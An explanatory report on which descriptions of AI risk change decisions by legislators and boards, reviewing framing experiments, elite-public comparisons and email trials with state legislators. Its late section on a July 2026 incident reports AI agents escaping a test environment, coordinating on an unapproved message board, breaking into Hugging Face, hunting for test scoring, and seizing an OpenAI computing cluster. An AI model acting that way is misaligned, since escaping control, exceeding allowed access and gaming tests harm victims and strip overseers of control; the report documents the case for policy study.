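# Which descriptions of AI risk change the decisions of boards and legislators

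## How a description of risk can change a decision

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) take many forms. A computer scientist may tell a legislature that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity (extinction risk). A parents' group may describe a chatbot that harmed a child, and a lawyer may tell a company's board what it would owe if its hiring software discriminated. Others estimate the probability of catastrophe, narrate a scenario of the next few years or compare AI with nuclear weapons. All of them want their listeners to act, for example by voting for a bill or paying for a safety audit.

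Political scientists and psychologists have studied for decades how the description of a problem affects people's response to it, mostly on subjects other than AI. They have usually measured questionnaire answers, and few have observed a real vote or budget. A claim that a description "works" therefore means little unless the reader knows which response the researchers measured, and in whom.

### Two kinds of framing

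Framing means describing an issue so that some considerations weigh more than others in the audience's judgment. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, distinguishes two kinds of framing. An equivalence frame restates a fact in a logically equivalent way, while an emphasis frame highlights one aspect of an issue over others.

Suppose testers send an AI system 100 requests for help with a cyberattack, and the system refuses 80. A memo to a legislator can report that the system blocked 80% of the requests or that it answered 20%. If 10,000 such requests arrive each day, the memo can also express the same failure rate as 2,000 answers a day or 730,000 a year. An emphasis frame would use other facts, such as the hospital that one of those answers helped to shut down or the damages the developer might have to pay. Unlike the 80% and 20% figures, these are separate claims, so a reader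 could accept one and dispute the other.

Whether to talk about extinction, jobs or children is a question of emphasis. According to Brugman, about nine in ten frames in political experiments are emphasis frames. Some scholars want to drop them because the results are hard to interpret. A message about chatbots and children may change people's answers because it shifts the weight they give to children's safety, because it tells them something they did not know, or because it brings children to mind just before the next question. Defenders reply that politicians and journalists spend much of their time choosing what to talk about, so emphasis experiments come closer to real debate.

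Logically equivalent frames can still convey different information about the person who chose them. A director who reads that the system "answered 20%" may reasonably infer that the writer considers this a poor result, since people tend to report failure rates when performance is bad.

### From attention to a binding decision

It helps to arrange the possible responses as an outcome ladder, from the cheapest to the most consequential.

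| Step | Legislator or staff member | Company director |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Opens an email, attends a briefing | Reads the paper, asks a question about it |
| Concern | Rates AI as a serious risk | Names AI among the company's main risks |
| Stated policy support | Tells a pollster that AI needs regulation | Tells a pollster that boards should oversee AI |
| Public commitment | Signs a statement, co-sponsors a bill | Announces a safety policy |
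| Binding decision | Votes for a law, rule or budget | Approves spending, halts a deployment |

Questionnaires mostly measure the second and third steps. In the survey for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, respondents rated on one seven-point scale whether AI presents an opportunity or a risk to society, and on another whether it requires regulation. The first item measures concern and the second measures stated policy support, and respondents give up nothing by agreeing with either.

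A way of describing a problem can succeed at one step of a decision and fail at the next. The clearest demonstration is a survey experiment by Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, reported in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*. In January 2020 they recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,510 US adults, randomly assigned them different texts and compared their answers. The texts covered hospital access, school graduation, drinking water or plastic debris in fish, and gave either the share of good outcomes, about 80%, or the share of bad ones, about 20%. Some respondents read only about the problem. Others also read about a policy to reduce it, described in the same positive or negative terms.

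Compared with the positive wording, the negative wording raised anger by an average of 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, worry by 0.47 and perceived seriousness by 0.48. It raised the priority that respondents wanted the government to give the problem by only 0.28, and when the researchers analysed the four issues separately, this effect was clear only for debris in fish. Among people who read about a policy, the wording made no detectable difference to approval or to willingness to support a petition or volunteer.

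Sahn and colleagues leave the reason open. One plausible explanation is that a proposal gives people something else to judge. The hospital policy would cost $10 billion a year and included tax incentives and regulatory reforms, and a respondent who had become angrier about distant hospitals could still dislike all of these. The study tested equivalence frames, which present the same facts in different words, on members of the public, so it does not show how a new fact about AI would affect a senator. It does show that researchers who measure only worry or anger can badly overestimate support for a remedy.

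Amsalem and Zoizner (2022), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 political framing experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small in the more realistic experiments, where people saw competing frames. Legislators nearly always see competing frames, because they tend to hear from industry lobbyists as well as safety advocates.

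Officials with similar concerns about AI can still differ by party on regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected county, municipal and township officials from 2022 and 2023. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of regulatory policies.

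*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combines a survey of state legislators with case studies of debates over AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois enacted between 2019 and 2022. Early on, lawmakers of both parties could agree, partly because nobody had yet tied AI to an issue associated with one party. Agreement weakened as lobbying became better coordinated and proposals moved from soft measures to firmer regulation. On this account, a description of AI risk affects legislators partly by linking AI to an existing political dispute. For example, a bill about police software becomes part of the dispute over policing, which is more heated than the one over insurance pricing.

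The later steps toward a decision also depend on people the message never reached. According to *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026), US state legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted roughly 100 laws. Each bill had at least one publicly committed sponsor, but most were not enacted. Legislators can also skip the earlier steps and vote for an AI bill without worrying about AI, because a party leader asked or because the provision was part of a budget.

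### Who decides, and with what time and knowledge

In a legislature, a warning usually reaches staff before it reaches a member, and in the US Congress staff are scarce. Kornberg and Whitehead (2026), in *Eight Solutions to Unstick Congress*, a reform agenda from the Brennan Center for Justice, note that members of the House of Representatives have been limited to 18 permanent staff each since 1975, and their offices rarely hire that many. Committee staff fell by 35% in the House and 15% in the Senate between 1997 and 2015. In the mid-1990s Speaker Newt Gingrich eliminated the Office of Technology Assessment, which had helped members understand science and technology. Neither chamber has a central technology committee, so hearings on technology are spread across many committees, none of which is responsible for the subject.

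Small groups of party leaders now write many bills and push them quickly to a vote, often bypassing the committees. An advocate could persuade every member of a committee without reaching the few leaders who control which bills come to the floor.

Congressional staff report heavy pressure. Goldschmidt (2024) surveyed 138 senior staff in late 2023 for *State of the Congress 2024*, and 81% of those who gave an opinion felt overwhelmed by the demands of the job. In an earlier survey in the same series, which Good Authority covered in 2017 in *Congress just doesn't know enough to do its job well*, only 6% of senior staff were very satisfied that members had adequate time and resources to understand and deliberate on legislation. Access to expertise may be improving faster than the time available, since the share very satisfied with access to nonpartisan policy expertise rose by 20 points between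 2022 and 2023.

Many officials outside Washington have not made up their minds about AI. In a survey by Hatz and colleagues, 52% of local officials said they would not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI in their position, while 30% said they would. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) summarised a March 2026 poll answered by 40 members of the Ohio legislature. Most of them used AI in their own legislative work, but 38% were undecided about whether government should use it more, and 20% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans had no view on who should regulate it.

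Undecided officials might be easier to influence. Sahn and colleagues note in their review of earlier experiments that wording tends to matter less to people with strong attitudes or prior knowledge. But a legislator with no view of AI probably has firm views about federal power, business regulation and the opinions of colleagues, and may rely on those instead.

Company directors work under different limits from legislators. Most sit on a board part-time, meet several times a year and act on papers that management has drafted, so management frames a risk before the board discusses it. A safety researcher's warning may reach the board as one line in a risk register, beside a cost estimate and a recommendation. Directors can ask for more or bring in an outside expert, but they seldom see the original warning. They also have a duty to the company, and no constituents or party to answer to. These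 differences make findings about legislators weak evidence about boards, and findings about the general public weaker still.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The main strength of survey experiments is that they assign texts to respondents at random, so a difference in answers larger than chance would produce must come from the text. Their weakness is the setting, in which respondents read a single message once, because someone asked them to, and answer immediately.

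A field experiment also assigns people at random, but in a real setting instead of a survey. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran one by emailing state legislators about AI policy. Field experiments measure real behaviour, though often only a small action such as opening a message, which is much easier to record than a change of mind. Some have measured votes, as in New Hampshire and Michigan, where researchers studying subjects other than AI arranged for constituents to contact randomly chosen state legislators and then compared recorded votes.

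Campaigns use focus groups to find out why a phrase succeeds or fails. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to rate a message as they hear it, so the campaign can see at which word their ratings fell. However, a dozen people cannot represent a population, and a high rating shows only that they liked the message.

Lobbying records and hearing transcripts concern real legislators doing their jobs. US lobbying disclosures name the client, the general subject and the money spent, but not the description of risk the lobbyist used. Transcripts do record what was said, so a researcher can trace a phrase from a witness's testimony into a senator's speech and then into a bill. But senators speak partly for the cameras, and one who repeats a witness's analogy may have held the same position for years. Public commitments raise the same doubt, since the British parliamentarians who signed a statement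 after briefings by the advocacy group ControlAI may already have agreed with it.

Case studies can follow a single bill from proposal to vote, which experiments rarely do, but their conclusions depend on which bills the researchers chose. Jacobson and colleagues examined only measures that became law, so their cases can show how supporters kept a coalition together but not whether supporters of failed bills used the same descriptions.

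Officials who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. An elite sample consists of people who hold or have held office or another senior decision-making role, and such people seldom answer surveys. Jacobson and colleagues wrote to 7,355 state legislators and heard from 129 offices, about 2%. The 138 staff in Goldschmidt's study were 5% of those invited. The state legislators who replied were fairly similar to the full population, with slightly more Republicans, but nobody can check whether they were unusually interested in AI.

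### How large a difference has to be

Even with perfect random assignment, two groups will differ a little by luck. Suppose 1,000 people read a neutral text about AI and 1,000 read a warning, and 50% of the first group and 55% of the second then support a law. The standard error measures how much such a gap would typically vary by chance:

√(p(1−p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the share of supporters in both groups combined, 52.5%. The result is √(0.525 × 0.475 × 0.002) ≈ 0.022, or about 2.2 percentage points.

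Researchers conventionally treat a gap as distinguishable from zero when it exceeds about twice the standard error, which is 4.4 points here, so the 5-point effect only just qualifies. The data are consistent with a true effect of anywhere from roughly half a point to more than nine points, and a headline that the warning "raises support by five points" would overstate the experiment's precision. If the researchers look at Republicans alone, with perhaps 500 in each group, the standard error rises to 3.2 points and the same 5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

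Elite samples are far smaller. If the Ohio pollsters had split their 40 lawmakers into two groups of 20 and given each a different message, the standard error of the difference would have been about 16 points, and only a gap of more than 30 points would have been statistically significant. With 129 offices, the standard error is still about 9 points. Experiments this small would miss almost any effect a paragraph of text could plausibly have, so a finding of no difference between two messages is weak evidence that they work equally well.

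The formula accounts only for chance. Among the local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed, agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 56% of 524 respondents in 2022 to 74% of 504 in 2023. Chance is very unlikely to explain this 18-point rise, because the standard error is about 3 points. But the researchers did not assign officials to receive particular messages. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, news coverage surged, and the researchers say they cannot rule out other influences over the same months.

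## Whether legislators respond to messages as the public does

Most experiments that compare messages about AI, including those that compare warnings of extinction with warnings of lost jobs or harm to children, recruit members of the public. Online panels can supply thousands of people within days, while letters to every state legislator may bring a hundred or so replies. Advocates then take the message that did best with the public to legislators. This makes sense if legislators react to messages much as other people do, or if they learn what voters think and follow it. Political scientists have tested both assumptions, almost entirely on subjects other than AI.

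### Experiments run on both groups

The most direct test is to give the same texts to samples of officials and citizens. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, collected such experiments for *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). The elite samples included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. For each treatment, Kertzer compared the effects among elites and the public. For example, if a text raised support for a policy by 6 points among officials and 10 points among citizens, he would test whether the 4-point gap was larger than expected by chance.

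The collection contained 162 such pairs, and in 39 of them (24%) the gap was statistically significant. But 162 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about eight significant results by chance, on average, even if there were no real gaps. Kertzer therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among significant results. The method ranks the results from strongest to weakest and applies a stricter limit to the stronger ones. Nineteen gaps (12%) remained significant. Kertzer concluded that in the other 88% of pairs, the effects on elites did not differ significantly in size from the effects on the public.

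Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, give reasons for caution about testing messages on the public alone. They read all 26 studies and removed 23 effects that were unsuitable for comparing officials with citizens. Twelve of these came from an experiment with newspaper op-eds, which also measured whether an op-ed on one issue changed opinions on other issues. The experimenters expected no such change, so finding none in either group is not evidence about how officials and citizens respond to arguments. Guntermann and Lenz then combined similar effects from the same study to make the estimates more precise, and looked separately at the treatments that had a detectable effect on anyone.

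| Treatment effects included | Number | Significant gap between elites and public, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All those in Kertzer's analysis | 162 | 19 (12%) |
| After removing 23 unsuitable effects | 139 | 16 (12%) |
| After also combining similar effects | 90 | 21 (23%) |
| Only those that moved the public | 28 | 12 (43%) |
| Only those that moved elites | 30 | 19 (63%) |

Guntermann and Lenz write that 28 of the 139 retained effects were significant among the public and 30 among elites. They seem to have counted these after combining similar effects, which would reduce the total to 90 and make the shares 31% and 33% instead of 20% and 22%. Either way, most effects in each group were not significant.

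The 88% figure includes experiments in which the message affected neither officials nor citizens. The test usually finds no significant gap between the groups in these cases, so they count as evidence that officials respond like everyone else. A message can have no effect when respondents skim the text or find it unpersuasive. Researchers can guard against this with a manipulation check, a question that shows whether respondents took in what the text was meant to convey, but they reported one for only 13 of the effects. Guntermann and Lenz found a significant gap in 7% of cases where neither group responded and in 63% of cases where both did.

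The higher percentages also need caution. In a small sample only large effects reach significance, so the treatments that "moved elites" include some in which chance exaggerated the elite response and widened the gap with the public. Guntermann and Lenz themselves consider 28 and 30 effects too few for strong conclusions. Their replication removes most of the support for the claim that officials and citizens respond alike, but does not establish that they usually respond differently.

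In one of the studies, by Steven Rosenzweig, members of the public expected voters to punish candidates who supported political violence, while politicians thought such support might, if anything, help the candidates.

Kertzer also compared opinions that no experimenter had tried to change, using 12 waves of paired surveys about US foreign policy from 1975 to 2018. After adjustment for demographic differences, the correlation between the answers of elites and the public ranged from 0.76 to 0.90 depending on the year, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Guntermann and Lenz found a correlation of 0.87 among the control groups of the paired experiments, which also covered other subjects. A high correlation means that the options most popular with one group tend to be most popular with the other. It would remain high even if officials were 20 points more cautious on every question, and it does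 not measure how either group reacts to a new argument.

### What a hundred officials can show

Small samples of legislators make the comparison harder still. If 100 legislators take part in an experiment, half of them read a warning about AI, and about half of the 100 support a bill, the standard error of the warning's estimated effect is about 10 percentage points. The 95% interval is then the estimate plus or minus about 20 points. If the warning appears to raise support by 2 points, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 22.

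Suppose researchers give the same warning to 1,000 members of the public and can measure their response to within about 6 points. The gap between the two groups' responses is still uncertain by about 20 points, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the legislators, so recruiting more members of the public would hardly help. If the warning truly moved the public by 10 points and the legislators not at all, the experiment would detect the difference only about one time in six.

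To show that legislators and the public respond alike, researchers need a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any difference that would matter. An interval of plus or minus 5 points would require about 1,500 legislators, roughly a fifth of all state legislators.

Conjoint experiments let researchers learn more from a small group by asking each person for several judgments, usually a series of choices between options that differ in several features. In Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024), a podcast interview, the political scientist Alexander Furnas described conjoint experiments in which congressional staff chose between hypothetical white papers. Staff were about 15 percentage points more likely to choose a paper from a source that shared their ideology, and a congenial message had a separate effect of about the same size. Tests on the public seldom reproduce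 this stage, in which staff decide whether a warning reaches the legislator.

### How politicians judge losses, past spending and their own side

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave the same decision tasks to serving politicians and to citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel (*Nonrepresentative Representatives*, 2017). The politicians answered on tablets or laptops during hour-long interviews (Sheffer and Loewen, *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*, Good Authority, 2018), so the interviewers could be sure that no assistant had answered for them.

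One task was a version of a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. In the original, a disease threatens 600 people and the government can choose between two programmes. One would certainly save 200 people, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Other respondents read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, an equivalence frame in which the first programme means that 400 people will certainly die.

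According to the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, 41% of the 154 politicians chose the gamble when the text described gains, and 80% chose it when the text described losses. Among 1,557 citizens, the share rose from 36% to 71%. The change in wording raised the share by 39 percentage points among politicians and 35 among citizens. This similarity is informative because both groups clearly responded to the wording.

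In the same tables, the estimates for smaller groups are much less precise. Among the 29 Israeli politicians, the estimated share choosing the gamble in the loss version was 69%, with an interval from 38% to 91%. A second treatment varied how accountable the politicians would be for their choice. Greater accountability seemed to make Belgian politicians less willing to gamble (45% against 65%) and Canadian ones more willing (68% against 52%). With 82 Belgians and 43 Canadians, chance is enough to explain this difference without invoking national political culture.

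Describing outcomes as losses made officials in this task more willing to gamble, because the safe option then looked like a certain loss. By the same logic, a lobbyist who tells legislators that an AI safety rule will certainly eliminate jobs in their state may make them more willing to accept the uncertain danger of having no rule. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in the experiment was choosing an AI policy.

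Another task concerned a government loan programme that had cost $500 million and returned either $50 million or $200 million less than planned. The department in charge wanted another $100 million to extend it. Of 382 politicians, 84% would have approved the extension, against 71% of 4,415 citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency among politicians to escalate a commitment after sunk costs (money already spent). But the department also projected that the extension would recover both the shortfall and the new money, so respondents who believed the projection had a good reason to say yes. Every version of the scenario included a shortfall, which makes it hard to separate the effect of past spending from greater trust in departments. If politicians do stick with past commitments, a legislator who has already backed a state AI project should be harder to persuade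 than one hearing about AI for the first time, and testing messages on the public would not show this difference.

Other differences were slight. Politicians chose whichever economic plan the text presented as the status quo 67% of the time and citizens 64%, with overlapping intervals. Sheffer and Loewen also write that politicians prefer immediate benefits especially when told that an election will take place during the wait. But in their tables, mentioning an election raised the amount politicians would need to wait two years from $14.0 million to about $14.65 million, a difference that chance could easily explain.

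Politicians also have interests that most voters lack. Bram (2025), in *Elitism versus Populism*, ran five experiments with about 300 state legislators, 900 local policymakers and 1,800 members of the public. Politicians supported the rights of political minorities more than the public did when asked about democratic principles in the abstract. Bram then put respondents in concrete situations, and in three of the experiments varied only whether their own party held the majority. In these situations, politicians and citizens were similarly willing to entrench their party's power. This willingness was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in highly competitive districts and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening.

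The politicians Bram studied responded to a policy's sponsor and agency. This is a reason to distrust abstract questions about AI policy, such as "Should government regulate AI?", and public message tests that leave out those details. A bill gives power to a particular agency, often under a governor or president from one party. A legislator who sincerely agrees that government should regulate AI may oppose the bill because the other party would run the agency.

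PoliSciData's *How Framing Steers What Politicians Pay Attention To* summarises an experiment in which Julie Sevenans and colleagues showed politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel short news summaries and asked how likely they would be to read more. Politicians reported more interest when a summary described conflict between political actors, or gave political actors responsibility for a problem, than when the conflict or responsibility was non-political. The experiment measured a stated intention to read, which is the lowest step of the outcome ladder. For AI, the result implies that legislators may be more interested in a story about a minister who ignored a warning than in one about a careless engineer. However, political conflict may also divide legislators along party lines.

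### Whether a message can reach officials through voters

Even if officials do not respond to a message as the public does, it could still influence them indirectly if it changed voters' minds and officials noticed. Each of these steps is less reliable than it seems.

Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, tested whether legislators would look at good information about their constituents. In two field experiments, they invited 2,346 sitting US legislators to use an online dashboard of constituents' opinions built from a large national survey. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11% opened it in the first study and 2.3% in the second. Those who did were no more accurate afterwards about what their constituents wanted.

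Kalla and Porter suggest that elected officials may resist factual information. Another explanation is overwork, since a legislator with few staff may ignore any unsolicited link. Because take-up was low, the experiments could have detected only a large gain in accuracy. They also tested a dashboard, which is easier to ignore than angry constituents who show up in person.

*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) found that senior congressional staff often misjudged opinion among the people their offices represented, usually as more conservative than it was. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) found the same bias among state legislative politicians of both parties, in surveys of 3,765 politicians covering nine issues. Researchers usually attribute such errors to the people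 officials hear from, such as corporate interest groups and unusually active constituents, according to *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025). An office that hears weekly from technology companies and rarely from anyone else could likewise underestimate its voters' support for AI regulation.

Errors about public opinion do not all lean conservative. Furnas and Timothy LaPira surveyed mostly unelected elites, including lobbyists, journalists and civil servants, about ten policies. Participants overestimated public support for policies they strongly favoured by about 12 percentage points, and underestimated it by about as much for those they strongly opposed. Kertzer and colleagues found the reverse in foreign policy, where elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was and so overestimated how much it disagreed with them.

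Kertzer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which people estimate a group's opinion by mixing their own view with a stereotype of the group. The more similar the group seems, the more weight they give their own view. For example, a legislator's support for AI regulation might be 80 on a scale of 100, while her stereotype of voters puts theirs at 40. If she gives her own view three quarters of the weight, she estimates voters' support at 70. If she sees voters as unlike herself and gives her own view only a quarter of the weight, she estimates 50. The calculation doesn't use voters' real opinion, so a campaign that changes it may not change her estimate.

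These errors are large compared with the effects of most messages. Raising public support for an AI law by five points would be a good result for a campaign, but it is less than half the 12-point error that Furnas found.

Correcting officials' mistaken beliefs changes their attitudes in some cases but not in others. Adam Thal, whom the Niskanen Center interviewed alongside Furnas, found that politicians overestimated their constituents' financial struggles, but that correcting the mistake did not really change their opinions. By contrast, Druckman, Kang and colleagues, in *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators’ support for undemocratic practices*, found that legislators became less supportive of undemocratic practices after learning they had misjudged people in the other party.

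Policy may also track public opinion more closely than officials' perceptions do, for instance because voters replace officials who badly misjudge it. The political scientist Peter Enns argued on the podcast Strength In Numbers that a common methodological choice had distorted a generation of research on responsiveness, and that democracy may work better than that research implied. If so, public persuasion could still influence AI laws over several elections, though it would be a poor way to win a vote next month.

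### What local officials believed about AI

The surveys of local US officials in 2022 and 2023 concern AI, unlike the paired experiments and the studies of misperception. But they measured officials' beliefs, not their responses to messages, so they show the existing beliefs a message would have to address.

Most officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues already expected harm from AI between 2025 and 2050. Across the two waves, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation and 64% expected data to become less secure. However, 62% thought AI would be good for US innovation. Their view of the longer term became more negative between the waves. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. In 2023, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one.

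Telling such officials only that AI will increase surveillance can do little to raise their concern. Their choice of remedy was less predictable. Nearly half (48%) expected AI to reduce jobs in their community, while 17% expected an increase. Retraining had 76% support, but only 24% favoured a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and 58% opposed it. Officials can therefore share an advocate's worry about jobs and still reject the advocate's remedy. Rules to keep AI systems safe, robust and fair had 72% support, and audits of hiring software for bias had 52%.

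Support for regulation rose much more among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, than among Democrats, from 75% to 84%. Support among Democrats had less room to rise, so the difference does not necessarily mean that Republicans were more open to persuasion. The second wave came two years before the rush of state AI bills in 2025, so this agreement between the parties may not have lasted.

Many officials had no existing opinion that a message about some large dangers could change. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflicts (26%) or the probability of a war between great powers (24%). Most (57%) also thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so a warning would have had to compete for their attention with roads, schools and other matters they expected to vote on.

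## Stories, real incidents and demonstrations

Legislators who have no opinion about AI may never read the messages meant to give them one. Advocates try to overcome this by making the danger concrete. They tell the story of someone an AI system harmed, or describe what AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) have already done. Some let legislators use a model themselves.

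Researchers disagree about whether stories should work better than giving people the facts. *Narratives as tools for influencing policy change* describes a "knowledge deficit" approach, which assumes that people resist expert advice because they do not understand the subject, and will accept the advice once someone explains the subject to them. Veselková's theory in *Narrative Policy Framework* assumes instead that people, including policymakers, do not automatically revise their beliefs when given new information, and that they respond more readily to narratives. AI policy is a hard test for this theory because legislators have an unusually good reason to want an expert's summary of a technical subject.

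### Six emails to 7,300 offices

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University, ran that test on serving legislators. Working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed about 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all of those in the United States, and invited them to a webinar in December. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

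Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. The emails combined three kinds of content with two emphases.

| Content | Economic or geopolitical emphasis | Social or ethical emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | A story, such as growing competition between the US and China | A story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error |
| Expert information | Neutral facts, with a fact sheet | Neutral facts, with a fact sheet |
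| Control | Background on the think tank, with a link to its website | Background on the think tank, with a link to its website |

Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the linked material, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it. According to the abstract of their article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control email, and narratives by 34%. They concluded that stories were just as effective as expert information. Offices were as likely to engage with emails that emphasized ethics as with those that emphasized economics, regardless of the legislator's party.

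The control email introduced an organisation that the office may never have heard of, while the other emails contained something about AI. The 28% and 34% increases therefore measure the effect of having any substance in the email, and the comparison between stories and facts depends on the much smaller gap between those two increases. The links also differed. A curious aide might click on a story about a wrongful arrest and ignore a link to a think tank's home page, without being any more interested in AI policy.

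Schiff and Schiff describe the narratives as "persuasive", but they measured attention, the lowest step of the outcome ladder. An aide who opens the story of Williams's arrest may want to restrict facial recognition, or may be helping a police department defend it. The experiment did not track the offices' opinions or votes.

### How many offices a 30% increase means

Neither the abstract nor Schiff and Schiff's account for the London School of Economics gives the share of offices that engaged with the control email, so the relative increase is hard to interpret. A 30% increase means 30 more offices in every thousand if that share was 10%, but three more if it was 1%.

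Another trial provides a rough substitute. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) emailed 6,509 state legislators in March and April 2021 about child maltreatment and its effects on mental health (*Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*). After the first email, 3.2% clicked the link to a policy brief and 0.3% asked for a consultation with the researcher. The year, audience and method were close to Schiff and Schiff's, but the subject was different and there was no webinar.

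| Assumed share engaging with the control email | Extra offices per 1,000 from expert information (+28%) | Extra offices per 1,000 from a narrative (+34%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 3 |
| 3.2% (the click rate in Purtle and colleagues' trial) | 9 | 11 |
| 10% | 28 | 34 |

Under the middle assumption, a campaign that emailed every state legislator in the country would get roughly 70 to 80 more clicks by adding substance to its messages. Requests for a meeting would rise far less. If 0.3% of offices ask for one, a 30% increase adds about one office per thousand.

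Under the same assumption, the experiment gives only weak evidence on whether stories or facts engage more offices. If Schiff and Schiff divided the offices equally, with about 2,430 in each of the three content groups, about 78 offices would have engaged with the control email, 100 with expert information and 104 with a narrative. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 14 offices between the last two groups, so the data would be consistent with narratives engaging anywhere from 23 fewer offices than expert information to 32 more. A higher base rate would narrow this range, but the experiment could still have missed a moderate advantage for either kind of email.

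Purtle and colleagues' trial also shows how relative figures can mislead. They emailed one group of legislators evidence of what child maltreatment costs their own states. In this group, 22.8% opened the first email, compared with 14.8% of those who received local data without the costs. The published increase is 42.6%, which is the 8-point gap divided by the average of the two rates. Dividing by the lower rate, as most readers would, gives 54%.

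The economic evidence increased opening only among Democrats and had no effect on clicks or requests for consultation. Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states, not individual legislators, to each version of the email, and the difference in opening rates was no longer statistically significant once their models accounted for this.

### Which legislatures responded

Offices in legislatures with greater capacity engaged much more with Schiff and Schiff's emails. Some state legislatures meet for only about a month a year, while others have many full-time staff. The simplest explanation is that a well-staffed office has someone whose job includes reading about new issues. A part-time legislator with another career may delete the same email between meetings.

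Offices were also more likely to engage if their state had not yet legislated on AI. They may have had more to learn, or fewer advisers competing to teach them. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in the two results, because the legislatures that most need outside information about AI have the least capacity to take it in.

The researchers could randomly assign the wording of the emails, but not legislatures' capacity or past laws. States that had legislated on AI by 2021 differed from the rest in wealth, politics and the size of their technology industries, and any of these could account for part of the pattern. The result about inexperienced states may also be out of date, since hardly any legislature can have missed AI after the rush of state bills in 2025. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, found that younger, wealthier, Democratic-leaning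 states lead on AI legislation, while older, poorer and conservative states are much less active. Advocates looking for legislatures new to the subject will therefore tend to find them in poorer states, which may not be able to afford many staff.

### Stories that lowered engagement or support

Other experiments with legislators suggest that the effect of a story depends on who tells it. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five randomised trials by Elizabeth Long and colleagues at Penn State. In each trial, they sent between 5,946 and 11,212 emails to federal and state legislators who had already shown an interest in substance use. When the sender wrote about their own experience of substance use, or their reasons for studying it, more legislators clicked on the attached fact sheet than in the control group. When the sender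 told someone else's story, legislators opened and answered the email less often and clicked less on the fact sheet.

Long suggests that a borrowed story, one about somebody else's experience, may seem inauthentic. Most stories about AI risk are borrowed, since safety organisations usually describe events that happened to other people. Schiff and Schiff's narratives were also borrowed, and they did better than the control, but Long's control emails already contained useful information about the subject, which made them harder to outperform.

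A story can also attract attention and still reduce support for a policy. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. Such support is closer to a decision than a click is. One possible reason for the backfire is that a story gives unsympathetic readers details to argue with. A legislator who reads about Williams's arrest may conclude that the problem was one careless police department that failed to check the match.

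The political scientist Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center about experiments in a Southern state legislature in which he randomly provided information about actual bills and looked for changes in legislators' positions. No comparable experiment has tested stories about AI.

### The Hugging Face incident

Until 2026, advocates who warned that people might lose control of AI had to rely mostly on laboratory tests and hypothetical scenarios. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

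Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unapproved shared message board. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 took part in the attack. Most of them stopped at once on 12 July, for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI learned of the attack only after 19 July, when agents in a separate test gained control of one of its own computing clusters and set off an alarm.

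According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's technical report in July described agents searching its datasets for the answers to their test, but METR later concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and added a week later that none of the models it planned to release soon had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face.

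### Dial tests with and without the incident

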